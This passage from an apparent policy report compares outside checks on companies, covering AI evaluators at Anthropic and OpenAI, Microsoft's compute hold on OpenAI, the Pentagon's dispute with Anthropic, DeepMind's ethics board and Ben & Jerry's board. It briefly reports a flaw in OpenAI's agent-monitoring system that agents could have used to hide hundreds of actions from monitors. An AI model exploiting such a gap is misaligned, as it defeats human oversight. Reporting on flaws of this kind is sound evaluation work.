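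McCandlish announced no change to Anthropic's training or releases in his reply. He promised a report on the company's view of the acceleration, including its position under the Responsible Scaling Policy, and new safety and security measures. The threshold is part of Anthropic's own policy, so METR can dispute the company's reading of it but cannot make Anthropic act as if it had been crossed.

Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. They gave OpenAI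 a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose any redactions.

OpenAI presumably wanted to fix those flaws once it knew about them. A recommendation to cancel a profitable release would be a harder test of an evaluator's influence. OpenAI's four new assessors have not yet reported.

### Who picks and pays the checker

A randomised trial in Gujarat, India, offers good evidence on why it matters who chooses an auditor. Certain industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 of these plants over two years. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a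 fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

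The plants with the new audits then reduced pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, and the worst polluters cut the most. Plants had good reason to take an honest report seriously, because the regulator could order them to close or cut off their utilities. The trial changed several incentives at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from independent payment alone.

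Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, much as the plants did under the old system, but payment is a smaller concern with METR. METR says that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but that companies give it access and tokens (usage of their models), which it also uses for research and engineering. Apollo Research excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks its new role looks much like contract work.

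Access is also valuable to an evaluator, and only the developer can provide it. A developer might not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it. METR's experience at Anthropic is mildly reassuring, because Anthropic granted it much wider access in October despite METR's critical review in May.

A government or an industry fund could assign and pay AI evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Checking the evaluators' accuracy would be harder. Two engineers can measure the same chimney and compare results, but Cotra argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether an advanced AI system might try to undermine human control. She thinks talk of "auditing" is premature when companies rarely make standardised, verifiable claims about risk.

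### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) provides some evidence that close supervision makes banks safer. It relies on the fact that Federal Reserve supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in their district, so a bank can receive more scrutiny than a similar bank elsewhere simply because its district has fewer large banks.

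The researchers matched such banks and compared them. Those under closer supervision held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, without growing more slowly or earning lower profits. The study was not a randomised trial, and it measured supervisory attention generally, not the effect of having examiners on site. It is still evidence that close oversight need not hold a company back.

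But bank examiners have legal powers. US examiners can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them can be a crime. The bank cannot choose whom they interview or end the inspection because it dislikes the findings. Their agencies can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its executives. An AI evaluator has only the access the developer has agreed to give, and has to persuade the developer to act on the findings.

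METR can tell the public that a company has understated a risk. This is one advantage it has over bank examiners, whose reports and ratings are normally confidential.

Supervisors can also leave their strongest powers unused, as FINMA did with Credit Suisse. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision of the bank.

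Another difference is the number of people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, whereas large banks have teams of resident examiners. The Hugging Face investigators had a similar problem. According to Mother Jones, they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work often contained errors or omitted key details.

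Anthropic and OpenAI could give evaluators' findings more force without new legislation. Anthropic's trust could replace directors who ignore those findings, and OpenAI's safety committee could refuse to approve a model until METR has finished examining its training run.

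## Suppliers and customers with a hold on a developer: Microsoft and the Pentagon

Trustees, safety committees and evaluators mostly have to persuade somebody else to act, but a company that rents computers to a developer can stop renting them, and a government that buys its product can stop buying. Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of compute for years, though it has never had a vote on OpenAI's board. The Pentagon had no seat on Anthropic's board when it tried to make the company change its terms in the winter of 2026.

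### Why compute is a strong lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for governing AI through its hardware. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs a data centre that is hard to hide. It is excludable, meaning that someone can deny a developer access to chips but cannot take back an algorithm the developer has already copied. It is also quantifiable, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

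Sastry and colleagues were writing mainly about governments, but a cloud supplier has similar influence over its customers. It knows roughly how much computing capacity each one uses and can switch it off. The researchers also warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power in whoever runs them, and that better chips and algorithms would let developers do more with less computing capacity.

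### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, the deal made Microsoft the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses and allowed OpenAI to operate only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI therefore could not train a large model unless Microsoft provided the computing capacity.

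OpenAI's board had one strong right in return. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and the board alone would decide when OpenAI had reached it. The directors never declared that it had, though doing so could have cut their largest investor off from the most valuable technology.

After Altman's return in November 2023, Microsoft obtained a non-voting observer seat on the board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that the new board had made enough progress that the seat was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in Europe and the United States were examining Microsoft's ties to OpenAI at the time, and the seat's drawbacks probably outweighed its benefits as a result. Microsoft kept its licence, data centres and claim on OpenAI's revenue.

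By then OpenAI needed more compute than Microsoft could supply. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank, and Microsoft's exclusivity was reduced to a right of first refusal on new capacity. But OpenAI still needed Microsoft to agree to its restructuring, and Ámbito describes almost a year of difficult negotiations before they settled in October 2025.

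Microsoft came out of those talks with about 27% of the new company. OpenAI also promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and its licence now ran to 2032 and covered models built after AGI. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it had taken away the directors' strongest right against it, which was to declare AGI by themselves. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify the claim.

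The two companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear on Azure first. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". A finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would therefore no longer end the payments, so the expert panel has much less to decide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that, in exchange for losing exclusivity, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products.

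| Date | Cloud | Microsoft's licence | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Azure only | Exclusive, but not for AGI | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| January 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | As before | As before |
| October 2025 | OpenAI can buy capacity anywhere; some products stay on Azure | To 2032, including models built after AGI | OpenAI commits to $250 billion of Azure services; Microsoft holds about 27% |
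| April 2026 | Any cloud for all products, normally Azure first | To 2032, no longer exclusive | OpenAI pays a capped revenue share to 2030; Microsoft pays none |

### What Microsoft's hold changed

Exclusivity determined where OpenAI could run its models and who it could sell them to. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April 2026 memo that the partnership limited the company's reach among business customers, according to Index.vn. Microsoft's say over OpenAI's restructuring delayed it for months and raised its price. In November 2023, the licence made Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff credible.

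These were commercial decisions, except for the last, which helped to bring Altman back. There is no public record of Microsoft using compute, money or the licence to delay an OpenAI model because it was unsafe.

Cutting off OpenAI's compute has also become much more expensive for Microsoft. Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter that ended in September 2026, almost 11% of its revenue, Infobae reports, so a one-month cut-off would lose it about $3.3 billion. It would also damage Microsoft's own products that rely on OpenAI's models, reduce the value of its stake (24% by September) and probably breach its contracts. In 2019 a cut-off would have cost Microsoft very little and stopped almost all of OpenAI's work, whereas now it would stop only part of it.

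Investors also have less financial influence over a developer once they have handed over their money. By the end of 2025, Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it had committed, according to Game Industry Library's summary of Microsoft's accounts, which left $1.3 billion to withhold. Two months later, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

Microsoft no longer has much control over where OpenAI gets its compute, but OpenAI has taken on large obligations to get this freedom. It added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services, Index.vn reports, and it is still committed to the $250 billion of purchases from Microsoft. It also made Amazon the only outside cloud company that can distribute Frontier, OpenAI's new platform for businesses, so some exclusivity has moved from Microsoft to Amazon.

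Microsoft, too, has reduced its dependence on OpenAI. It has added Anthropic's Claude models to parts of its Copilot products (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*), and it is building its own frontier models, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026). This makes the two companies less vulnerable to each other, but it also means that no single supplier could now halt OpenAI's work, even in an emergency. Several would have to act together, and each would give up revenue that a less worried competitor might collect.

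### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon had a different kind of leverage, as a customer of Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute that followed.

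In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred Claude from carrying out mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks without human control. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

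Anthropic had little operational control over whether the military followed these limits, which existed only in a contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them on Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, and could not directly see how the military used it, so it might never have found out about a violation.

The Pentagon objected to the limits anyway. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department's partners. Or he might compel it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence. The threats were contradictory because they implied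 that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and indispensable, and Lin later counted this against the government.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do any business with the company. Formal letters dated 3 March followed. This was the first time an American company had been designated a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

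### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code covers defence procurement, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets agencies exclude suppliers that pose a supply chain risk.

Lin ruled on section 3252 on 27 August, almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a risk. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had gone much further.

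On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, but held that FASCSA does not. Their concern was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon's finding only had to be reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA also requires malicious intent.

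The courts also differed on how much Anthropic's technical power over Claude mattered. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov once it was running on military systems. In Lin's view, that left only the government's complaint that it could not trust the company. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

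The majority was right that this is a form of control, because although a customer can run today's model without the developer's help, the developer decides what the next version will refuse to do. But every company that trains models for the military has the same control, so it is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

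The FASCSA designation stands for now. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. This is much narrower than what Trump and Hegseth announced in February. In the section 3252 case, the government's lawyers conceded that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

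### What the Pentagon got for it

The Pentagon did not get the terms it wanted. Anthropic kept both restrictions through nine months of pressure, and in November it completed a record stock market listing with the designation still in force. The original contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The ban on contractors was a more serious threat, but the courts and the government's concessions reduced it. A customer's hold on a developer depends on how much the developer needs its business, and Anthropic did not need the Pentagon's very much.

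The Pentagon got other suppliers. In September it was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The move took months, and the military relied on Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, said the department was no longer using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two uses in the court record.

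Faced with the same demand, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's deadline and, by its own account, accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. Its stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons rely heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change. But OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, with safety systems it controls and its own security-cleared staff involved. If the arrangement works that way in practice, OpenAI gave up some of the formal authority that Anthropic had insisted on and kept more operational control.

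Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes the Pentagon's relationship with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as intimate. The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of these dealings, so outsiders trying to learn what a military customer can demand of a developer depend on leaks, lawsuits and the companies' own summaries.

### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

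In June 2026 the government used another of its powers, with much faster effect. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the government cited national security and issued an export control directive that required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and gave no specific details of the concern, according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day.

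Fable 5 stayed offline for about 18 days. This is the clearest case so far of an outside body stopping a frontier model that its developer wanted to keep selling. It meets most of Rosenbacke and colleagues' test, because the authority and the date are known and the stop took effect within hours. The government used a legal power that Anthropic was not willing to defy, and did not need a board seat, a contract or access to Anthropic's servers.

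Although the order applied only to foreign nationals, Anthropic had to shut out Americans as well, presumably because it could not reliably tell its users apart. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners, and they offer no obvious way to require better safeguards for a model that only Americans use, or to stop a dangerous test inside a company.

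### What a seat adds

Microsoft's brief time as an observer on OpenAI's board suggests that commercial power over a developer does not bring advance notice of its decisions. A cloud supplier can see that a customer has started an unusually large job, but not the test results, staff objections or proposals awaiting a board vote. In November 2023 Microsoft had enormous power over OpenAI, but it got only minutes' warning that the board was firing Sam Altman, a decision it would have wanted to prevent. An observer would at least have been entitled to notice of board meetings, although directors determined to keep a secret can meet informally.

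Suppliers and customers with power over a developer also have their own purposes. Microsoft's directors answer to its shareholders, so it is unsurprising that the company used its position to secure a stake, a licence and $250 billion of orders. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, must put the mission first when it considers a release. Public office does not guarantee that kind of restraint. The Pentagon saw its duty to the public as a reason to remove safeguards that the private developer tried to keep.

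A recognised right also makes a refusal easier to defend. If Microsoft switched off a training run because it thought the model was dangerous, OpenAI could sue for breach of contract and point out that Microsoft sells competing models. The Pentagon's attempt to punish Anthropic led to a ruling that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully. By contrast, when OpenAI's committee formally asked for a delay to two models, nobody could reasonably dispute its right to do so.

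The two kinds of influence can be combined. Sastry and colleagues discuss a system in which several parties would have to consent before the chips for an especially risky training run could be unlocked, much as launching a nuclear weapon requires more than one person. If a safety committee's consent were required, it could block such a run without relying on an engineer to carry out its order. Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust is known to have this power.

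## Boards promised to companies being bought: DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's

Founders who sell their company outright can ask the buyer for a board to protect the company's purpose after the sale. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, sold itself to Google in 2014 on the promise of an ethics board. Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for its political campaigning, had obtained an independent board when it sold itself to the consumer goods group Unilever in 2000. A 66-page contract set out that board's powers.

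### DeepMind's ethics board

Google paid $600 million for DeepMind, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*. DeepMind later declined to say who sat on the ethics board, and neither company has published the board's terms, its minutes or any decision it made, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had the authority to stop a project or ever tried to.

Google controlled the resources DeepMind needed to operate. It covered DeepMind's large losses, according to techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, and provided the computers on which DeepMind trained its models. Google also used much of DeepMind's commercial work, such as the speech generator WaveNet and features for Android phones.

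DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get a stronger guarantee. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and head, told staff that the negotiations had failed. He added that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

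Most of this account comes from a May 2021 report by Parmy Olson in The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Olson relied on unnamed people for the founders' reasoning and Hassabis's announcement. It is more certain that DeepMind remained part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It is unclear whether the board Hassabis described was the one Google had promised in 2014. Either way, most of the members of the board he described would work for the company they were supposed to restrain.

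By then the founders had little to bargain with. Google already owned DeepMind and could refuse their proposals without losing it, unless enough researchers threatened to leave. Google could also reasonably object to giving up control of a laboratory it had bought and funded for seven years. An independent DeepMind would still have needed another company's data centres, as OpenAI did.

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to avoid falling behind competitors (Alba and Love, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, 2023). Hassabis ran the combined unit, so he gained staff and computing capacity even as the prospect of a separate company disappeared. But that influence came with his job, and in August 2026 Axios reported that he was leaving the post to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist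 (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). There is no public sign that an ethics board had a say in either change.

### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Unilever's offer valued Ben & Jerry's at $326 million (Unilever, 2000). *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012) rejects the popular story that corporate law forced the directors to accept. If the directors were free to refuse, they could demand guarantees in return for accepting.

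*Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022) reproduces the merger agreement, which fixed Ben & Jerry's board at eleven seats. Seven went to independent directors, a company called Meadowbrook Lane filled two, Unilever filled one, and the chief executive held the last. The independent directors named their own successors each year, and Unilever, as the only shareholder, had to elect them. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

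The Ben & Jerry's board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could block the chief executive from introducing a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if a majority of the board reasonably decided that this was inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity. Unilever controlled finance, operations and anything else the agreement did not give to the board.

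The agreement also specified who could go to court over which clause.

| Matter | Who decides | Who can sue, apart from the companies themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing independent directors | The independent directors | Any director in office at the time, or a nominee Unilever refused |
| Removing an independent director | A majority of the independent directors | Any director in office at the time |
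| Social mission | The board has primary responsibility | Nobody named |
| Products, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, unless a board majority objects | Nobody named |
| Appointing and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of the board | Nobody named |
| Annual business plan | Unilever, if it cannot agree with the board and the chief executive | Nobody named |
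| Job cuts, the company's base in Vermont and its living wage | Unilever, within agreed limits | Two named people, at Unilever's expense |

Ben & Jerry's agreement with Unilever gave two directors the right to sue Unilever at Unilever's expense, but only over matters such as employee benefits, jobs and a fund for socially minded businesses. At the time of the sale, Food Online (2000) reported this right as a guarantee of the social mission. Only a party to the agreement could enforce the clauses on the social mission and the brand, and the party on the sellers' side was Ben & Jerry's itself, which Unilever was about to own.

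### The dispute over sales in the occupied territories

The board seems to have had real influence for two decades. It prevented the closure of a factory in Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ingredients, according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The memorandum also quotes Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief counsel at the time of the sale, as saying of the board's permanence, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." It is a brief by the company's charitable foundation and the independent directors in a lawsuit against Unilever, so it gives one side's account.

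In 2021, the board decided to end sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territories. According to the brief, Unilever supported the decision at first but later sold the rights to the brand there without the board's consent. The board could veto actions by the chief executive, but Unilever had made this sale itself. The directors could argue that the sale breached the agreement, which forbade Unilever to prevent Ben & Jerry's from meeting its obligations, but they could not stop the sale without going to court.

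The board sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled that December, leaving the sale in place. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to give $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. It later agreed to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers.

### Blocked statements and a new chief executive

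The next disputes were about what Ben & Jerry's could say in public. According to the brief, Unilever blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza in December 2023 and threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members if they went ahead. The directors say Unilever blocked three more statements on Gaza within six months. In January 2025, it allegedly stopped a post about the minimum wage, healthcare, abortion and climate change because the post mentioned Donald Trump. Unilever denies censoring the company, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

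The directors could approve a statement, but they needed staff to publish it, and the staff worked for a chief executive whom Unilever could dismiss. The brief alleges that in February 2024 Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business, told the chief executive, Dave Stever, to "fix" his board and added, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don’t change." A year later, another executive allegedly told Stever to limit the board's access to management.

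In March 2025, Unilever told the board that it intended to replace Stever within days. The directors say they had four days to respond and did not receive the documents they needed, so they argue that Unilever did not consult them in good faith. Unilever says Stever resigned voluntarily. The agreement left the final decision to Unilever once it had consulted the directors properly.

Jerry Greenfield, who founded the company with Ben Cohen, resigned that September from a role that had become ceremonial. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he said the company had lost the independence "in perpetuity" that he and Cohen had negotiated.

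Ben & Jerry's has continued some of its campaigning. In September 2026, a spokesperson told Food Processing that the company had just criticised the Trump administration over mail-in voting and was promoting a flavour with an anti-authoritarian theme (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight, Ben & Jerry’s Shows its New Social*, 2026). This weakens the claim that the brand has been silenced altogether, but it does not show who decides which causes the company may take up.

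### Magnum changes who may be a director

Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025 and kept a 19.9% stake, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. The directors say Magnum had told investors that the spin-off would not change Ben & Jerry's governance. Within ten days, Magnum introduced new rules on who could be a director.

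These rules limited independent directors to nine years on the board, including years already served, and required directors to sign a new code of conduct. The time limit disqualified Mittal, who had joined the board in 2008, and two others. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had left by 23 January 2026, and that the remaining two had links to the parent company and Unilever. The independent directors had nominated Chris Miller, a former head of the company's social mission work, but they say Magnum first welcomed him and then refused to seat him.

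Magnum says the changes are consistent with the merger agreement and ordinary corporate governance. There is a reasonable case for limiting terms on a board that chooses its own successors, and the original agreement did require directors to accept Unilever's code of conduct. But it set no maximum term and barred Unilever from removing independent directors on its own initiative, and a retroactive term limit has the same effect as removing them. The directors add that most of those Magnum removed had served for less than nine years.

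Mittal has since sued Unilever for defamation, alleging a campaign to make her leave, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026).

The Ben & Jerry's Foundation had received more than $68 million from Unilever over 24 years. It joined the directors' lawsuit in March 2026 and said Magnum had stopped funding it, although Magnum said it remained committed to funding the foundation. The merger agreement guaranteed annual donations for only ten years. After that, the company could stop donating if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

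### The August 2026 ruling

The directors filed their second lawsuit in November 2024. On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven claims and part of an eighth, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. He acknowledged that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its members' power to sue, but held that the agreement listed all their powers and that suing on the company's behalf was not among them.

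The ruling decided who could bring the claims but not whether Unilever had censored the company. Castel let the former directors continue their challenge to the eligibility rules, consistent with the merger agreement, which lets individual directors sue over removals. A dispute over payments due under the 2022 settlement also continues, with Magnum replacing Unilever as the main defendant.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and said it intended to replace the foundation entirely. Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, reported that Cohen objected that the company had appointed them improperly. The company said the appointments gave it the governance the merger agreement requires. The former directors may still win in court, but in the meantime the new ones can exercise the board's powers.

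By late October the board had five members, and Cohen and Greenfield were exploring a plan to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give its employees shares. Magnum would have to agree, but it said Ben & Jerry's was not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*.

### What a contract adds to a promise

The Ben & Jerry's contract achieved much more than Google's promise to DeepMind is known to have achieved. It preserved a board that chose its own members for 25 years, and it gave the directors enough legal standing to obtain a settlement in 2022. The contract is public, so outsiders can compare what Unilever and Magnum did with what Unilever agreed to, which nobody outside Google can do for DeepMind's ethics board.

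Timing helps explain the difference. The Ben & Jerry's directors got their guarantees in writing while Unilever still needed them to approve the sale, and Anthropic likewise set up its trust before selling shares to the public. DeepMind's founders were still asking for a new legal structure years after Google bought the company.

But the contract protected the board's membership better than its decisions. Directors could sue if Unilever replaced them unlawfully, but if it overrode them on the social mission, only a company that Unilever owned could sue. The expected penalty for breaking the mission clauses was therefore small. Unilever may have taken the risk of a penalty more seriously in 2022, before any court had ruled on who could enforce those clauses.

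Unilever probably also came to have more to gain from breaking the promise, because the board could draw it into disputes about Israel or the president of the United States. A promise to keep a factory open costs money but does not carry that risk. The planned separation of Magnum gave Unilever another reason to restrain the board. According to the brief, a Unilever executive warned Stever in February 2025 that the directors' behaviour would make a public listing harder.

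Better drafting could have closed some of these gaps. The agreement could have let directors sue over every clause at Unilever's expense, barred new eligibility rules without their consent and required their approval to dismiss the chief executive. Ben & Jerry's remained a separate company with its own products, so it was clear what its board oversaw. Even with a similar contract, it would have been much harder to say which projects a DeepMind board was entitled to stop once Google had combined DeepMind's staff and research with Google Brain's.

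Lawsuits are also slow. Two years after the Ben & Jerry's directors filed their second suit, no court had decided whether Unilever had the right to block their statements. If an AI developer released a model over its board's objection, customers could be using that model and its successors long before a judge ruled on whether the board had the right to refuse the release.

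## State seats and state vetoes: TikTok in the United States and US Steel

Governments can often win more concessions in a sale than founders can, because some sales need government permission. The US government used this power with both the video app TikTok and the steelmaker US Steel. It sought to remove Chinese influence from TikTok, and settled for new owners, a new board and a security partner. It let a Japanese company buy all of US Steel, but kept a veto over a short list of decisions.

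### Project Texas

TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, had first offered inspection instead of a sale. Under Project Texas, a 2023 proposal, it would store American users' data in the United States, set up an independent board and let US officials examine its code (Fortune, 2026). Its partner on the project was Oracle, an American cloud computing company.

Officials worried that China could obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched. Moving the data to Oracle's computers dealt with part of the first problem. The second was more difficult because TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which picks each user's next video, can favour or suppress a subject in ways that are hard to detect, as US officials warned in Fortune (2025).

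In July 2024 David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, told a federal court that inspecting the code was not enough, because TikTok's algorithms ran to about two billion lines and Oracle estimated that a review would take three years. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, and ByteDance would presumably have kept changing the code in the meantime. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator, cites Newman's declaration in a letter to TikTok's new American company.

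More reviewers could have shortened the work. But Newman also argued that reviewing the code could not show that TikTok would use its features for harmless commercial purposes. A setting that makes certain videos less prominent looks much the same whether a moderator or a government asked for it.

### What British inspectors found at Huawei

Britain had already tried close inspection of a Chinese supplier. Engineers at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), in Banbury, examined the equipment Huawei sold to British telephone networks. HCSEC belonged to a Huawei subsidiary, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set HCSEC's technical work, and a government-led oversight board reported on it every year.

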